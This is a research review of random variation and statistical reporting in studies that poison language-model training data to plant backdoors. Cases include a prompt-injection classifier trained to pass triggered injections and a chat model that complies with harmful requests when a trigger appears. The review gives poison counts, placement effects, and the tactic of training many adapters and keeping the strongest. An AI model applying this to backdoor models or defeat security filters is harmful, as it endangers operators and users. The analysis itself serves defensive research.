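# Random variation and statistical reporting in language-model poisoning studies

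## What is a poisoning experiment, and where does chance enter it?

Data poisoning means placing malicious examples in a model's training data to change its behaviour. Language models are vulnerable because they learn to produce text from very large datasets that nobody reads in full, and developers take much of that data from public websites, shared repositories and outside contributors. To study the threat, researchers insert a small number of malicious examples into a training set, train a model on it and measure how often the model misbehaves.

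Many of these experiments plant a backdoor, a behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or another feature such as writing style. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) examined 65 papers and found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for changes to the training data, while others also use it for changes to the training procedure. "Data poisoning" has the narrower meaning, in which the malicious examples alone cause the harm.

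### One backdoor experiment from start to finish

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained a small open model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, to label user prompts as INJECTION or BENIGN. A prompt injection is text written to make an AI application disobey its operator. Such a classifier works as a security filter, and a backdoor in it would let anyone who knows the trigger get injections past it. Lelle left the model's original weights unchanged and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that people can share as a separate file.

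The clean training set held 546 labelled prompts. To poison it, Lelle picked a number of prompts labelled INJECTION at random, say 25, and copied them. Lelle then put the trigger, a short phrase citing an internet standard, in front of each copy and changed the copy's label to BENIGN. Lelle added the copies to the original prompts, which kept their true labels. Each chosen prompt therefore appeared twice in the training set, once without the trigger and labelled INJECTION, and once with the trigger and labelled BENIGN, so only the trigger could account for the difference in labels. Training ran for 200 steps of 16 examples each, or between five and six passes through the data.

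Lelle then took two measurements on 116 test prompts not used in training. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test prompts on which the model behaves normally. With 25 poisoned examples, one adapter labelled 111 of the 116 correctly, or 95.7%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the attacker's intended behaviour. Lelle put the trigger in front of the 60 test prompts that were injections, and the same adapter called all 60 BENIGN, an ASR of 100%. An adapter trained without any poison called one of the 60 BENIGN, an ASR of 1.7%. It had no backdoor, but classifiers make mistakes, so this rate is the baseline for judging a low ASR.

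In symbols, with *n* triggered test prompts,

ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n,

where sᵢ is 1 if the response to prompt *i* shows the intended behaviour and 0 if it does not. The general definition that Fendley and colleagues give also allows values in between, for attacks whose success is a matter of degree, such as how insulting an answer is.

Some attacks need no added trigger. Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, introduced a method called AutoPoison and used it to make models mention a fast-food brand in answers to everyday questions. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, trained models to include a chosen name, place, year or animal in their output whenever they performed a particular task, such as writing a poem from a title. In these studies the success rate is the share of responses to ordinary or target-task prompts that contain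 the planted content, and the same statistical questions apply to it as to the success rate of an attack with a trigger.

### Poison count and poison rate

The poison count is the number of poisoned training examples, and the poison rate is their share of the whole training set. A count of 100 is a rate of 10% in a training set of 1,000 but 0.1% in a training set of 100,000, so neither figure means much without the size of the training set. Studies with the same rate can have very different counts. At a rate of 1%, *PoisonForge* used 10 poisoned examples, while Shu and colleagues used 520 because their training set had 52,000 examples.

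The denominator used to calculate the percentage of poisoned examples also varies. Lelle divides by the 546 clean examples, which makes 23 poisoned examples 4.2%. The paper also gives 4.2% for 25 poisoned examples, but 25 is 4.6% of the clean examples and 4.4% of the full set of 571. These discrepancies are small, but the differences in poison count that some studies try to resolve are also small. The count is therefore safer to compare than the percentage.

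It also matters whether the poison is added to the clean data or replaces some of it. Shu and colleagues swapped clean answers for poisoned ones and kept the total at 52,000, so more poison meant less clean data. Lelle added poisoned copies and removed nothing, to keep the model's exposure to clean examples constant. That exposure still fell slightly because the number of training steps was fixed, so 25 poisoned examples took up about 140 of the 3,200 places that clean examples would otherwise have filled.

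### Where chance enters

Chance first enters before training. An experimenter who wants 25 poisoned examples must pick 25 prompts to alter, and some prompts may implant the backdoor better than others. If a language model writes the poisoned text, its wording can also vary by chance. In *PoisonForge*, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote up to three versions of each poisoned answer, a second model scored how naturally the planted content fit, and the pipeline kept the best version.

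Next, the training software shuffles the examples, divides them into batches, and computes each update to the model from one batch. With 25 poisoned examples among 571 and batches of 16, a batch contains 0.7 poisoned examples on average, and about half of the batches contain none. Depending on the shuffle, several poisoned examples may fall in a single early batch, or they may be spread evenly across batches.

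A LoRA adapter adds pairs of small matrices to a pretrained model, and researchers usually fill one matrix of each pair with random numbers before training. Two adapters trained on the same data in the same order can therefore start and finish with different weights. Researchers avoid this source of variation if they update only the pretrained model's existing weights, which already have values. Dropout also introduces chance by switching off a random part of the network's internal signals at each training step, so that the model relies less on any one of them. Lelle set dropout to zero, and the *PoisonForge* adapters used 1%.

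Hardware also contributes. Computers round decimal numbers, so the sum of a long list depends very slightly on the order of addition. Graphics processors split such sums among many parallel units, and the order can change from one machine or software version to another. Each training step builds on the previous one, so these tiny differences can grow. The poisoning literature offers only limited evidence of the effect. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) ranks tasks by how likely an attacker is to have poisoned them. When the ranks for six trained models were recomputed using different code for the same operation, five did not change and one moved from ninth to tenth. In a separate test, the attacked task ranked first for models trained with seed 7 but sixth for a model trained with the same seed on a different computing set-up. The lists of competing tasks also differed,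 so hardware is only one possible explanation.

Chance also affects the testing of a trained model. Lelle's 60 injection prompts are a sample of everything an attacker might type, and another 60 would probably have given a somewhat different ASR. Sampling adds more variation because the model draws each next piece of text at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next piece, so the same prompt gives the same answer, apart from rounding effects. Lelle used greedy decoding, as did Shu and colleagues. Both 2026 studies of task-level poisoning used sampling, and each ASR in *Localize-and-Detect* is based on 90 responses, three for each of 30 prompts.

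Finally, large experiments usually use software to decide whether each response counts as a success. A text-matching grader always gives the same text the same verdict, so it repeats its errors. The one in *PoisonForge* may miss "Guatemalan" when the target is "Guatemala", which would bias the ASR downward in every run, and repeating the experiment would not reveal this. A language-model grader, such as the GPT-3.5-turbo model Shu and colleagues used to judge refusals, can also give different verdicts on the same response. In *Localize-and-Detect*, the main automated judge scored 150 responses a second time and gave the same score to 92% of them, while a second judge agreed with the first on only 46%. Those scores rated the quality of the work on a three-point scale, and yes-or-no verdicts on attack success may well be more consistent. Still, the figures are a reason to test a model grader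 before trusting it.

### What "three seeds" means

Computers generate random-looking numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting number, the seed. The same seed yields the same sequence. A training program may use one seed for everything or separate seeds for separate steps, so the statement that a team "used three seeds" leaves open what actually varied. Four poisoning studies that each used three seeds varied different things:

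| Study | Seeds | What changes with the seed | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | 0, 1, 2 | Which examples from a pool of 5,200 carry poisoned answers | Total size of the training set |
| *PoisonForge* | 1, 21, 42 | Which poisoned examples enter the training set | Model and attack design |
| Lelle | 1, 2, 42 | Poison selection, adapter initialisation and data order, all together | Poison count, clean examples, training settings |
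| *Localize-and-Detect* | 42, 43, 47 | Adapter initialisation and the trainer's own seed, together | The poisoned text |

The standard deviations from these designs are not comparable, and each needs to be read with care. Shu and colleagues, for example, tested poison rates from 1% to 10% of 52,000 examples. At 1%, the seed determines which 520 of 5,200 candidate examples are poisoned. At 10%, all 5,200 are poisoned whatever the seed, so a narrow error bar would not show how much the choice of examples matters.

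*PoisonForge* tried the three data seeds on three of its twelve models, and also had each trained model answer the test prompts three times. The error bars in its main results chart come from those repeated answers, so they show how much one trained model's answers vary but not how much retraining would change the results.

Lelle's single seed captures more of the random variation because it changes poison selection, initialisation and data order together. With dropout at zero and greedy decoding, little else in training is left to chance. However, the design cannot separate the effects of these three sources. Lelle attributes the wide spread of results at intermediate poison counts to the particular examples drawn, which may be right, but an unlucky initialisation or shuffle would look the same in the results. Distinguishing these explanations would take some runs that keep the poisoned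 examples and change everything else, and others that change only the poisoned examples. *Localize-and-Detect* includes a seed comparison of the first kind, for a different attack, in which the model was retrained on the same poisoned text. That comparison changed initialisation and trainer seed together, so it cannot separate their effects.

Publishing the seed is good practice because it lets others try to repeat a run, though the resulting model may differ, especially on different hardware or software. Even an exact repeat only reproduces the same random choices. If seed 42 happened to pick 25 unusually effective examples, ten exact repeats would all use those examples and give the same result, without showing what would happen with seed 43. Using one seed across a whole study doesn't hold chance constant either. Shuffling a list of 570 examples and a list of 571 with the same seed generally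 gives unrelated orders, so two runs with different poison counts under seed 42 also differ in the order of their examples.

### Prompts within runs, runs within configurations

A configuration is one fixed choice of model, data, poison count and training settings. A run is one complete training of one model under that configuration, and run-to-run variation is the difference in outcome between runs of the same configuration. Test results nest inside this structure: responses belong to prompts, the answers to a set of prompts belong to one run, and runs belong to a configuration. The ASR that a researcher observes in run *r* is then

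observed ASR = μ + uᵣ + eᵣ,

where μ is the average over all the runs the configuration could produce, uᵣ is how far this particular trained model departs from that average, and eᵣ is the error from testing it on a limited number of prompts and responses. More test prompts shrink eᵣ. They leave uᵣ exactly where it was.

Suppose half of the models trained under some configuration learn the backdoor completely and the other half do not learn it at all. The average ASR is 50%. A team that trains one model and tests it on 10,000 prompts will report a precisely measured ASR very close to either 100% or 0%, and either figure will badly misrepresent the configuration.

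For the same reason, three of Lelle's runs tested on 60 prompts each yield 180 answers but only three independent trainings. The runs also share the same 60 prompts, so if those happen to be easy for the attacker, all three results will be too high, and further retraining will not correct this. The main set in *Localize-and-Detect* contains 108 poisoned models, each with its own configuration but all with the same training seed. Comparing them shows a great deal about how the outcome changes with the design of the attack, but does not on its own show how much any one model's result would change if it were trained again.

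How much the average matters depends partly on who does the training. An attacker who can only add examples to someone else's dataset gets one run, with a seed the victim picks, and cannot retry if the backdoor is weak. The attacker Lelle describes trains the adapter and can test it before publishing. That attacker could train ten adapters and keep the one with the strongest backdoor, in which case the best run is a better guide to the danger than the mean.

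## How much does the result change when the same attack is run again?

The same poisoning attack can have a strong effect in one run and no visible effect in another. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. In instruction tuning, developers train a model on many tasks, each written as an instruction with its answer. The attack was meant to make the model fail at any task whenever the input contained a chosen phrase. They put the phrase into some training inputs and replaced the correct answers with the phrase. They varied the number of poisoned training tasks from 2 to 72 while keeping the total at 756 poisoned examples, and tested the models on 119 tasks outside the training set.

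The loss here is the number of points a model's score fell when the trigger phrase appeared in the test inputs. Even an unpoisoned model lost 8.1 points, since swapping a new name into a text can make the reference answer wrong. With 18 poisoned tasks, the loss ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points across runs, compared with 42.9 to 46.0 points with 36 poisoned tasks. The weakest run with 18 tasks was therefore no worse than the unpoisoned model, and the strongest was within the range for 36 tasks. A team that trained only one model with 18 poisoned tasks could have honestly reported either result.

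Wan and colleagues do not say how many runs produced these ranges or what changed between runs. A range tends to widen with more runs, so the two ranges are hard to compare exactly. They chose the tasks to poison at random, and a draw of 18 tasks may sometimes miss the kinds from which the behaviour spreads best, while a draw of 36 is less likely to miss them.

The same paper describes a separate classification attack, meant to make models label any text that mentions "James Bond" as positive. The training set had about 5,000 examples, of which 20 to 400 were poisoned. Each point on the curve of results against poison count came from a newly trained model. The curve was irregular, and the 11-billion-parameter model departed from the trend at 200 poisoned examples. Wan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model three times at each count, with different poisoned examples and seeds,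 and the average result mostly rose with the count. They wrote that averaging "resolves this issue". Averaging does help to find the trend, but it doesn't predict the result for the one model that a victim trains.

The AutoPoison experiments in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* included a similar check. For each poison rate, the team drew the poisoned examples with three seeds and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the results, both for planting a brand name and for making models refuse harmless requests. The standard deviations appear only as error bars, and the team drew no conclusion from them. The main results come from 48 trained models, covering three model sizes, two attacks, two ways of writing the poison and four poison rates. Since 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 48, each configuration had one run. In those runs, the middle-sized model learned to refuse fastest. There is no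 obvious reason why a medium-sized model should be the most vulnerable, and one unusual run could produce the same result.

### Three draws of ten poisoned examples

*PoisonForge* repeated its attacks across many more configurations. Sun and colleagues used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and planted four kinds of content: a year, a bird, a Central American country and a singer. They planted each kind in four ways, using either one fixed term or any member of the category, and mentioning it either once or five times per poisoned example. For each of the 48 combinations, or cells, they trained the model three times, each time with a different draw of ten poisoned examples.

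The reported median standard error across seeds was 5.1 percentage points, and the mean was 5.6. However, the appendix uses both "standard error" and "standard deviation" for the variation between seeds. The standard deviation measures how far individual runs typically fall from their average, while the standard error measures the uncertainty of that average and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. It is therefore unclear whether the standard deviation in a typical cell was 5.1 points or, if 5.1 is a standard error from three runs, 8.8 points.

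The paper's main text reports standard deviations below 7 points, which holds for averages over the four kinds of content, where high and low results partly cancel. Some individual cells varied far more. Gemma-2-9B had an ASR of 63.7 ± 16.2% when the poison mentioned one fixed singer five times, and 61.3 ± 13.0% when it mentioned one fixed year five times. Qwen-2-7B had an ASR of 57.0 ± 16.0% in one of the cells for countries. Sun and colleagues attribute these outliers to the wording of the few poisoned examples that each seed selected.

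Randomness in sampling the answers seems to matter less. Sun and colleagues compared their usual random sampling with greedy decoding on the same three models, and the ASR of a configuration changed by 1.8 points on average.

The paper argues that no seed reverses its main findings, which is convincing for the large effects. Across all 12 models in the benchmark, mentioning a fixed term five times gave an average ASR of 57.7%, compared with 26.0% for one mention. That gap is several times the usual difference between seeds, and five mentions beat one with every seed. Years were also always the easiest category to plant, and singers the hardest.

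Smaller differences are less reliable. The paper's headline result is that 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% ASR in their most vulnerable configuration. Three of the 11 had best scores of 70.8%, 72.9% and 73.7%, so another seed could put them below 70%. Each best score is also the highest of 16 configurations trained with one seed. Picking the highest score favours lucky runs as well as strong configurations, so a repeat of the winning configuration would tend to score lower.

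Some single-run results also depart from the expected trend. In a small test on another task, Sun and colleagues doubled the poison count from 10 to 20, and ASR rose in seven of eight configurations. In the eighth it fell from 19.6% to 9.0%, which they suggest may be due to the particular examples drawn. In another test, they planted the year 1997 in outputs of different lengths. ASR was 35.1% for 100-word outputs, 4.4% for 500 words and 13.2% for 1,000 words, although the average over all models fell steadily with length. Reversals like these show that chance can outweigh the effect under study.

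### The LoRA adapter sweeps

Lelle looked most closely at how the variation changes with the poison count. Lelle first trained one adapter at each of six counts, all with the same seed. ASR was 1.7% with no poisoned examples, 0% with 3 and 5, 1.7% with 10, and 100% with 25 and 50. Lelle pointed out that these results could come from a backdoor that switches on abruptly somewhere between 10 and 25 examples or from a gradual rise with large differences between seeds. To tell the two apart, Lelle trained 30 more adapters, three at every count from 15 to 24.

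| Poisoned examples | Mean ASR over three seeds (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1 | 8.6 |
| 16 | 30.6 | 6.8 |
| 17 | 39.4 | 7.9 |
| 18 | 45.6 | 13.9 |
| 19 | 56.1 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 72.8 | 17.1 |
| 21 | 78.9 | 15.5 |
| 22 | 68.9 | 21.7 |
| 23 | 91.7 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 93.9 | 6.4 |

The apparent jump in ASR turned out to be a gradual rise. Lelle divides it into three parts: a weak effect at 15 to 17 examples, high variation at 18 to 22, and near-complete success at 23 and 24. This is a reasonable rough description, but three runs give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation. The low standard deviation at 19 examples, its peak at 22, and the fall in mean ASR between 21 and 22 could all be due to chance.

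The standard deviations are probably a little low as well. Lelle also trained three adapters with a different trigger and 25 poisoned examples, and their ASRs were 81.7%, 90.0% and 66.7%. The paper gives their standard deviation as 9.7 points, which results from dividing by the number of runs. The usual formula for a sample divides by one less than the number of runs and gives 11.8 points. If the main sweep also divided by the number of runs, its highest standard deviation would be closer to 27 points under the sample formula than the reported 21.7.

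The 100% result at 25 examples comes from a single adapter. Later parts of the paper describe it as a three-seed result with a standard deviation of at most 2.4 points, but the repeated runs stop at 24 examples, and 2.4 points is the standard deviation at 23. The results at 23 and 24 make high success at 25 likely, but they don't show that every seed would reach 100%.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 learned the backdoor from fewer examples, and again the runs differed most partway up the slope:

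| Poisoned examples | Lowest ASR (%) | Mean ASR (%) | Highest ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 25.6 | 58.3 |
| 7 | 58.3 | 66.1 | 78.3 |
| 10 | 75.0 | 85.0 | 98.3 |
| 15 | 91.7 | 96.1 | 100.0 |

With 5 poisoned examples, the three adapters had ASRs of 3.3%, 15.0% and 58.3%. To show that the larger model is easier to attack, the paper's list of contributions gives 58% as the result for 5 examples, which is the highest of the three runs and more than twice their mean. The larger model probably is easier to attack, because its average ASR at 10 examples was 85.0%, while the smaller model's only adapter at that count scored 1.7%.

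Results varied even more on the 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Lelle trained three adapters on it with 25 poisoned examples each. One had an ASR of 27% to 30%, another 88% to 97%, and the third 72% to 90%. The mean was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 31.2 points. Someone who had trained only the first adapter might have concluded that Llama is resistant to the attack.

Each of those adapters has a range because Lelle tested it more than once and got different results. Lelle describes differences of one to three prompts out of 60, but the change from 71.7% to 90.0% is 11 prompts. Random sampling can't be the reason, since the tests used greedy decoding. The Qwen adapter that had scored 100% on 60 prompts had an ASR of 73.3% in a later experiment with 30 inputs. Lelle attributes this to the smaller test and the use of one seed, but if those 30 inputs had come from the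 original 60, all of them should have succeeded again. The inputs, the software or the formatting must have differed, so part of the variation in published ASRs may have nothing to do with training.

No seed was consistently favourable. Lelle describes seed 42 as relatively favourable, and it did give the best result on the larger Qwen model with 5 examples. But it gave the worst of the three results with the second trigger. In the main setting, seed 42 scored 25.0% with 15 examples and 66.7% with 20, both below the average for that number of examples.

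Lelle suggests that the choice of poisoned examples explains the spread. The seed controls that choice, so seeds 1, 2 and 42 should have picked the same three sets of 25 prompts whenever the dataset and poison count were the same. These seeds led to very different results on Llama, but on the smaller Qwen model with a more restricted adapter, the ASRs were all between 51.7% and 55.0%. If the code did draw the same sets, either their effect depended on the model and adapter, or the differences on Llama came from initialisation and shuffling.

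### Why results vary most while a backdoor is taking hold

Results vary most between runs when the amount of poison is intermediate, because small differences in the choice of examples or the order of the training data can then decide whether the model learns the backdoor. Repeated runs agree when there is so little poison that none of them learns the backdoor, or so much that all of them do.

The simplest version of this idea gives every run its own sharp threshold. Below the threshold the ASR is 0%, and from the threshold upwards it is 100%. Suppose that five runs have thresholds of 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 poisoned examples. The numbers are invented, but they show what a researcher would see:

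| Poisoned examples | Runs with a working backdoor | Mean ASR (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 | 1 of 5 | 20 | 40 |
| 19 | 2 of 5 | 40 | 49 |
| 21 | 3 of 5 | 60 | 49 |
| 23 | 4 of 5 | 80 | 40 |
| 25 | 5 of 5 | 100 | 0 |

The mean attack success rate (ASR) rises steadily, and a line through the points crosses 50% at 20 examples. But every run has an ASR of either 0% or 100%, which a chart of only the means would not show.

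If *p* is the share of runs whose threshold is at or below a given poison count, the mean ASR at that count is *p* and the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The standard deviation is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 50 percentage points when *p* is 0.5.

In a gentler version, ASR rises gradually within each run, and chance shifts the whole curve left or right. If *g* is the shape of the curve and *K*ᵣ is the position of the curve in run *r*, the ASR with *k* poisoned examples is *g*(*k* − *K*ᵣ). For small shifts, the standard deviation of ASR is roughly the slope of the curve multiplied by the standard deviation of *K*ᵣ. Results again vary most where the curve is steepest, but individual runs can have intermediate ASRs.

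A gradual rise within one run is plausible for Lelle's classifier. The model outputs the label with the higher probability, and the margin will be wider for some injections than for others. A weakly learned trigger may change the label of a doubtful case but not that of a blatant injection. As the trigger's influence grows, more of the 60 test prompts would have their labels changed. Lelle did not test this explanation.

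The results from Wan and colleagues best fit a sharp threshold. Poisoning only two tasks caused a loss of 10.6 points, barely more than the clean model's 8.1, while poisoning 36 tasks caused a large loss in every run. At 18 tasks, the results ranged from almost no effect to almost the full effect. The experiment kept the total amount of poison fixed and varied how many tasks it was spread across, but the pattern is still what we would expect from a threshold. Without the individual results, we can't tell whether other runs at 18 tasks fell between the two extremes.

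Lelle's main sweep rules out the possibility that each run of that attack either succeeds completely or fails completely. At 19 poisoned examples, the mean ASR was 56.1% and the standard deviation was 5.5 points. The three adapters' ASRs must therefore all lie within eight points of the mean, so each backdoor worked on roughly half of the prompts. Even at 22 examples, where the runs differed most, no run can have had an ASR below about 38%. If each of those runs had succeeded or failed completely, with the same mean of about 67%, the standard deviation would have been 47 points, more than twice the published figure.

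The gradual version fits the data better. Between 16 and 24 poisoned examples, mean ASR rose by about 8 points for each added example, and the standard deviations at 18 to 22 examples averaged about 15 points. Chance therefore shifted the curve by about two poisoned examples, or less if individual curves are steeper than the average curve. On the steep part of the curve, even this small shift changes the measured ASR a great deal.

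The outliers in *PoisonForge* are also consistent with gradual curves. The three cells with the largest published spreads had mean ASRs of 57% to 64%, and their spreads are too small for any of the runs to have been near 0%, so the attacks on those models were partly effective too.

The results for the restricted adapters are harder to explain. These adapters had a rank of 8, compared with 16 in the main experiments. Rank sets the size of the small matrices and so how much the adapter can learn. Their mean ASR was 52.8%, near the middle of the scale, but the three runs differed by only 3.3 points. A rank-8 adapter's ASR may level off near 50% however many poisoned examples are used. The curve would then be flat at that point, and small shifts would have little effect. Lelle trained rank-8 adapters only with 0 and 25 poisoned examples, so the shape of their curve is unknown. Until someone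 tests other counts, an intermediate ASR is not enough to predict high variation.

Variation in ASR also has to shrink near 0% and 100% because ASR cannot go beyond those limits. Lelle reads the small standard deviation at 23 examples as a sign that the choice of poisoned examples no longer matters. That choice may still affect how strongly the model learns the trigger, but the difference won't show up in ASR once the attack works on nearly all test prompts.

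### The same runs on the ordinary task

Fine-tuning without poison also gives different results with different seeds, so some of this variation might come from retraining itself. Lelle's adapters allow a direct comparison because each learned an ordinary task and a backdoor in the same run. Across the main sweep, mean clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8%, with a standard deviation under 2 points at every poison count. ASR varied by up to ten times as much across the same seeds.

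The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference. The classifier learned its ordinary task from 546 clean examples, and by the end of training it did that task well with every seed. It had to learn the backdoor from about 20 examples, so a few unhelpful ones would make up a larger share. Performance on the ordinary task might vary just as much if a model had to learn it from so little data.

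A developer cannot infer from stable accuracy that a backdoor is also stable. The Llama adapters trained with seeds 1 and 2 both labelled 95.7% of the ordinary test prompts correctly. When the trigger was present, the first let through fewer than a third of the injections and the second about nine in ten.

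## Does it matter when and where the poison appears in training?

Putting all the poison at the start or the end of training can make a backdoor much weaker than spreading the same examples throughout. But random shuffling almost never produces such extreme placements, so experiments that use them are weak evidence about why two ordinary runs differ. A placement has a systematic effect if it changes the average result over many runs. Runs with the same placement still differ because of other sources of chance.

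### One shuffle is one draw

When training software shuffles the data, it draws one placement of the poison from an enormous number of possibilities. If *P* is the placement of the poisoned examples, the variance of ASR across runs has two parts:

Var(ASR) = Var(mean ASR given *P*) + mean of Var(ASR given *P*).

The first part would be zero if every placement had the same average result, and the second would be zero if placement alone decided the outcome. A study that trains one model per shuffle can measure only their sum.

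To separate the two parts, researchers have to keep the placement fixed while varying everything else. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) defined such a measure for ordinary training data in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*. They fix one batch at a chosen position, shuffle all the others many times, and average how well the final model performs on the fixed batch. Repeating this for each position shows how position affects performance, averaged over the orders of the other batches. Retraining a large model for every shuffle would take too much computation, so they estimate the final weights mathematically from the records of one training run. A poisoning study with small models could retrain for each shuffle instead.

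Random shuffling rarely puts all the poisoned examples near one end of training. If training makes a single pass through the data and *k* poisoned examples are placed at random, their average position is expected to be halfway through, with a standard deviation of 1/√(12*k*) of the run's length. That is 6.5 percentage points for 20 poisoned examples and 1.8 for 250. The chance that all 20 fall in the last quarter of training is about one in a trillion. With only three poisoned examples it is one in 64, so luck in placement matters most for very small attacks.

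An attacker who controls the order of the training data can do far more damage than chance would. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), researchers attacked models by changing only this order. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard method of training on one batch at a time. Depending on the model and the ordering, the damage varied widely, with test accuracy falling by 80 percentage points in one case and by less than two in another. Data-poisoning studies normally assume a weaker attacker. In *Localize-and-Detect*, for example, Sun and colleagues assume the attacker has no control over the order.

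### Mixed, early and late poison

In October 2025, a research team published detailed experiments on where poison is placed in training, alongside its better-known finding that about 250 poisoned documents could compromise models of very different sizes. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a three-word trigger. The poisoned examples paired harmful requests containing the trigger with compliant answers. The training set also included harmful requests without the trigger, which the model was meant to refuse, and ordinary harmless examples.

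The team tested three arrangements of the training data: everything shuffled together, the poisoned examples and the refusals in a block at the start, and the same block at the end. It tried training sets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and its charts highlight the median of five runs for each poison count.

The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were shuffled into the rest of the training data. Putting them at the end worked about as well with 100 or more examples, but 20 were not enough. Attacks at the end also needed fewer poisoned examples in the smaller training set, where less harmless training came before them. That earlier training seems to have made the backdoor harder to learn. The team had no good explanation and described the result as a sign of path dependence, meaning that an example's effect depends on what the model has already learned.

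The paper contradicts itself about poison placed at the start of training. The appendix text says that 20 early examples are sufficient, but a chart caption in the same appendix says that early poison is "mostly ineffective". Neither passage gives an attack success rate. The text also argues that later harmless training does not completely remove a backdoor learned from 20 early examples, so "sufficient" may mean that the backdoor still works some of the time, and "mostly ineffective" may describe how weak it has become. The two passages may also refer to measurements at different points in training. Either way, the paper is poor evidence that 20 early examples produce a strong backdoor in the finished model.

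The medians may also hide successful runs. If the median of five runs is near zero, at least three failed, but the other two may have succeeded. Lelle's experiments showed that runs can differ greatly at poison counts where a backdoor is only starting to work, and 20 examples may be such a count here. The team also tested fewer counts for the early and late blocks than for shuffled data, so the results don't show exactly how many poisoned examples a late block needs before the attack begins to work.

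Moving the poison into a block also puts the poisoned examples closer together and moves the refusals with them. When the examples are shuffled, the model trains on harmful requests throughout, with both poisoned responses and refusals. After an early block, it trains only on harmless examples. The experiment therefore compares three whole training schedules, and the difference between them may not come from the position of the poison alone.

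### Why late poison can fail

The learning rate, which scales how far each update moves a model's weights, was constant in the experiments above. Developers often lower it during training, and the team repeated the comparison with a rate that started at 0.00005 and fell linearly. Shuffled poison worked about as well as before, but late poison became ineffective even at counts that had worked with a constant rate. The team attributed this failure to the tiny learning rate at the end of training.

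If the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, it averages half its starting value over the whole run, but only 1% of that value over the last 2% of training. A poisoned example in that final stretch therefore has, on average, about a fiftieth of the learning rate of a randomly placed example.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) studied the same trade-off for ordinary data in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. They tested finished models on their own training batches, in the original order, to see which parts of training the models had retained best. They then trained ten models with 610 million parameters, each with a block of computer code in a different tenth of the training data. When the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the best place for the code was before the drop, and code in the final tenth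 came too late to have its full effect.

Part of their explanation comes from the arithmetic of AdamW, the usual method for updating a language model's weights. AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, by an amount that depends on a setting called weight decay. If ηᵢ is the learning rate at step *i*, λ is the weight decay and *T* is the number of steps, the share of update *i* that remains in the final weights is

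cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ).

The update at step *i* contributes more when the learning rate at that step is high, and every later step shrinks that contribution a little. The last updates therefore contribute most if the learning rate is constant, but almost nothing if it falls to zero.

Early updates have a further disadvantage. Later training moves the model to a region where the old update may no longer help, even if it is still present in the weights. Bergsma and colleagues therefore multiply two terms to predict how well a model retains data from a point *t*, measured as a fraction of training:

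retention = c(*t*)^p × *t*^m,

where *p* and *m* are numbers fitted to observed curves, and c(*t*) is the contribution cᵢ, rescaled. When weight decay is very weak, c(*t*) simply follows the learning rate. For a rate that falls in a straight line to zero, retention is then proportional to (1 − *t*)^p × *t*^m, which is zero at both ends and highest at *t* = *m*/(*m* + *p*), somewhere in the middle.

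This agrees with the Llama results under a falling learning rate, where both early and late poison did badly and shuffled poison did well. The agreement is only suggestive, because Bergsma and colleagues fitted their formula to models trained from scratch on ordinary text. The formula also cannot explain why 20 late examples failed at a constant learning rate, where it predicts that the latest data has the most influence.

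### What models forget

The weakness of early poison fits a broader pattern in which models forget text from early in training. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of language models to see what the models would memorise. Six one-billion-parameter models each received all the inserted text within a different half or quarter of training. The model given the text only in the first quarter had not memorised it by the end of training. The model given it only in the last quarter had memorised more than a model given the same text throughout.

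Both models received the text within a quarter of training, so crowding cannot explain the difference between them. Wei and colleagues trained only one model for each period, so the run-to-run variation is unknown. Still, each model received hundreds of thousands of insertions, and a gap between no memorisation and strong memorisation is unlikely to come from one unusual random seed.

The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work that found the same tendency for models to forget examples from early in training unless the examples are repeated. The suggested cause is parameter drift, in which updates from later data overwrite what the model learned before. A poisoned example that appears once in a long training run is subject to this drift, while one in a small fine-tuning set is usually repeated on every pass.

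However, forgetting can reverse during training. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked email addresses and found that models kept forgetting some and memorising others throughout training. Some forgotten addresses became extractable again after the model trained on text that shared short word sequences with them. If backdoors behave in the same way, the content of the clean examples that follow the poison could matter as well as their number.

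Models may also learn best before the end of training. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, cites evidence that models absorb text most readily when they are 10% to 20% of the way through. A very new model has plenty of capacity but may not yet grasp language well enough to store a passage. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) estimated how much the final model would change if a given example were removed from a given step, and found the largest effects early and late in training.

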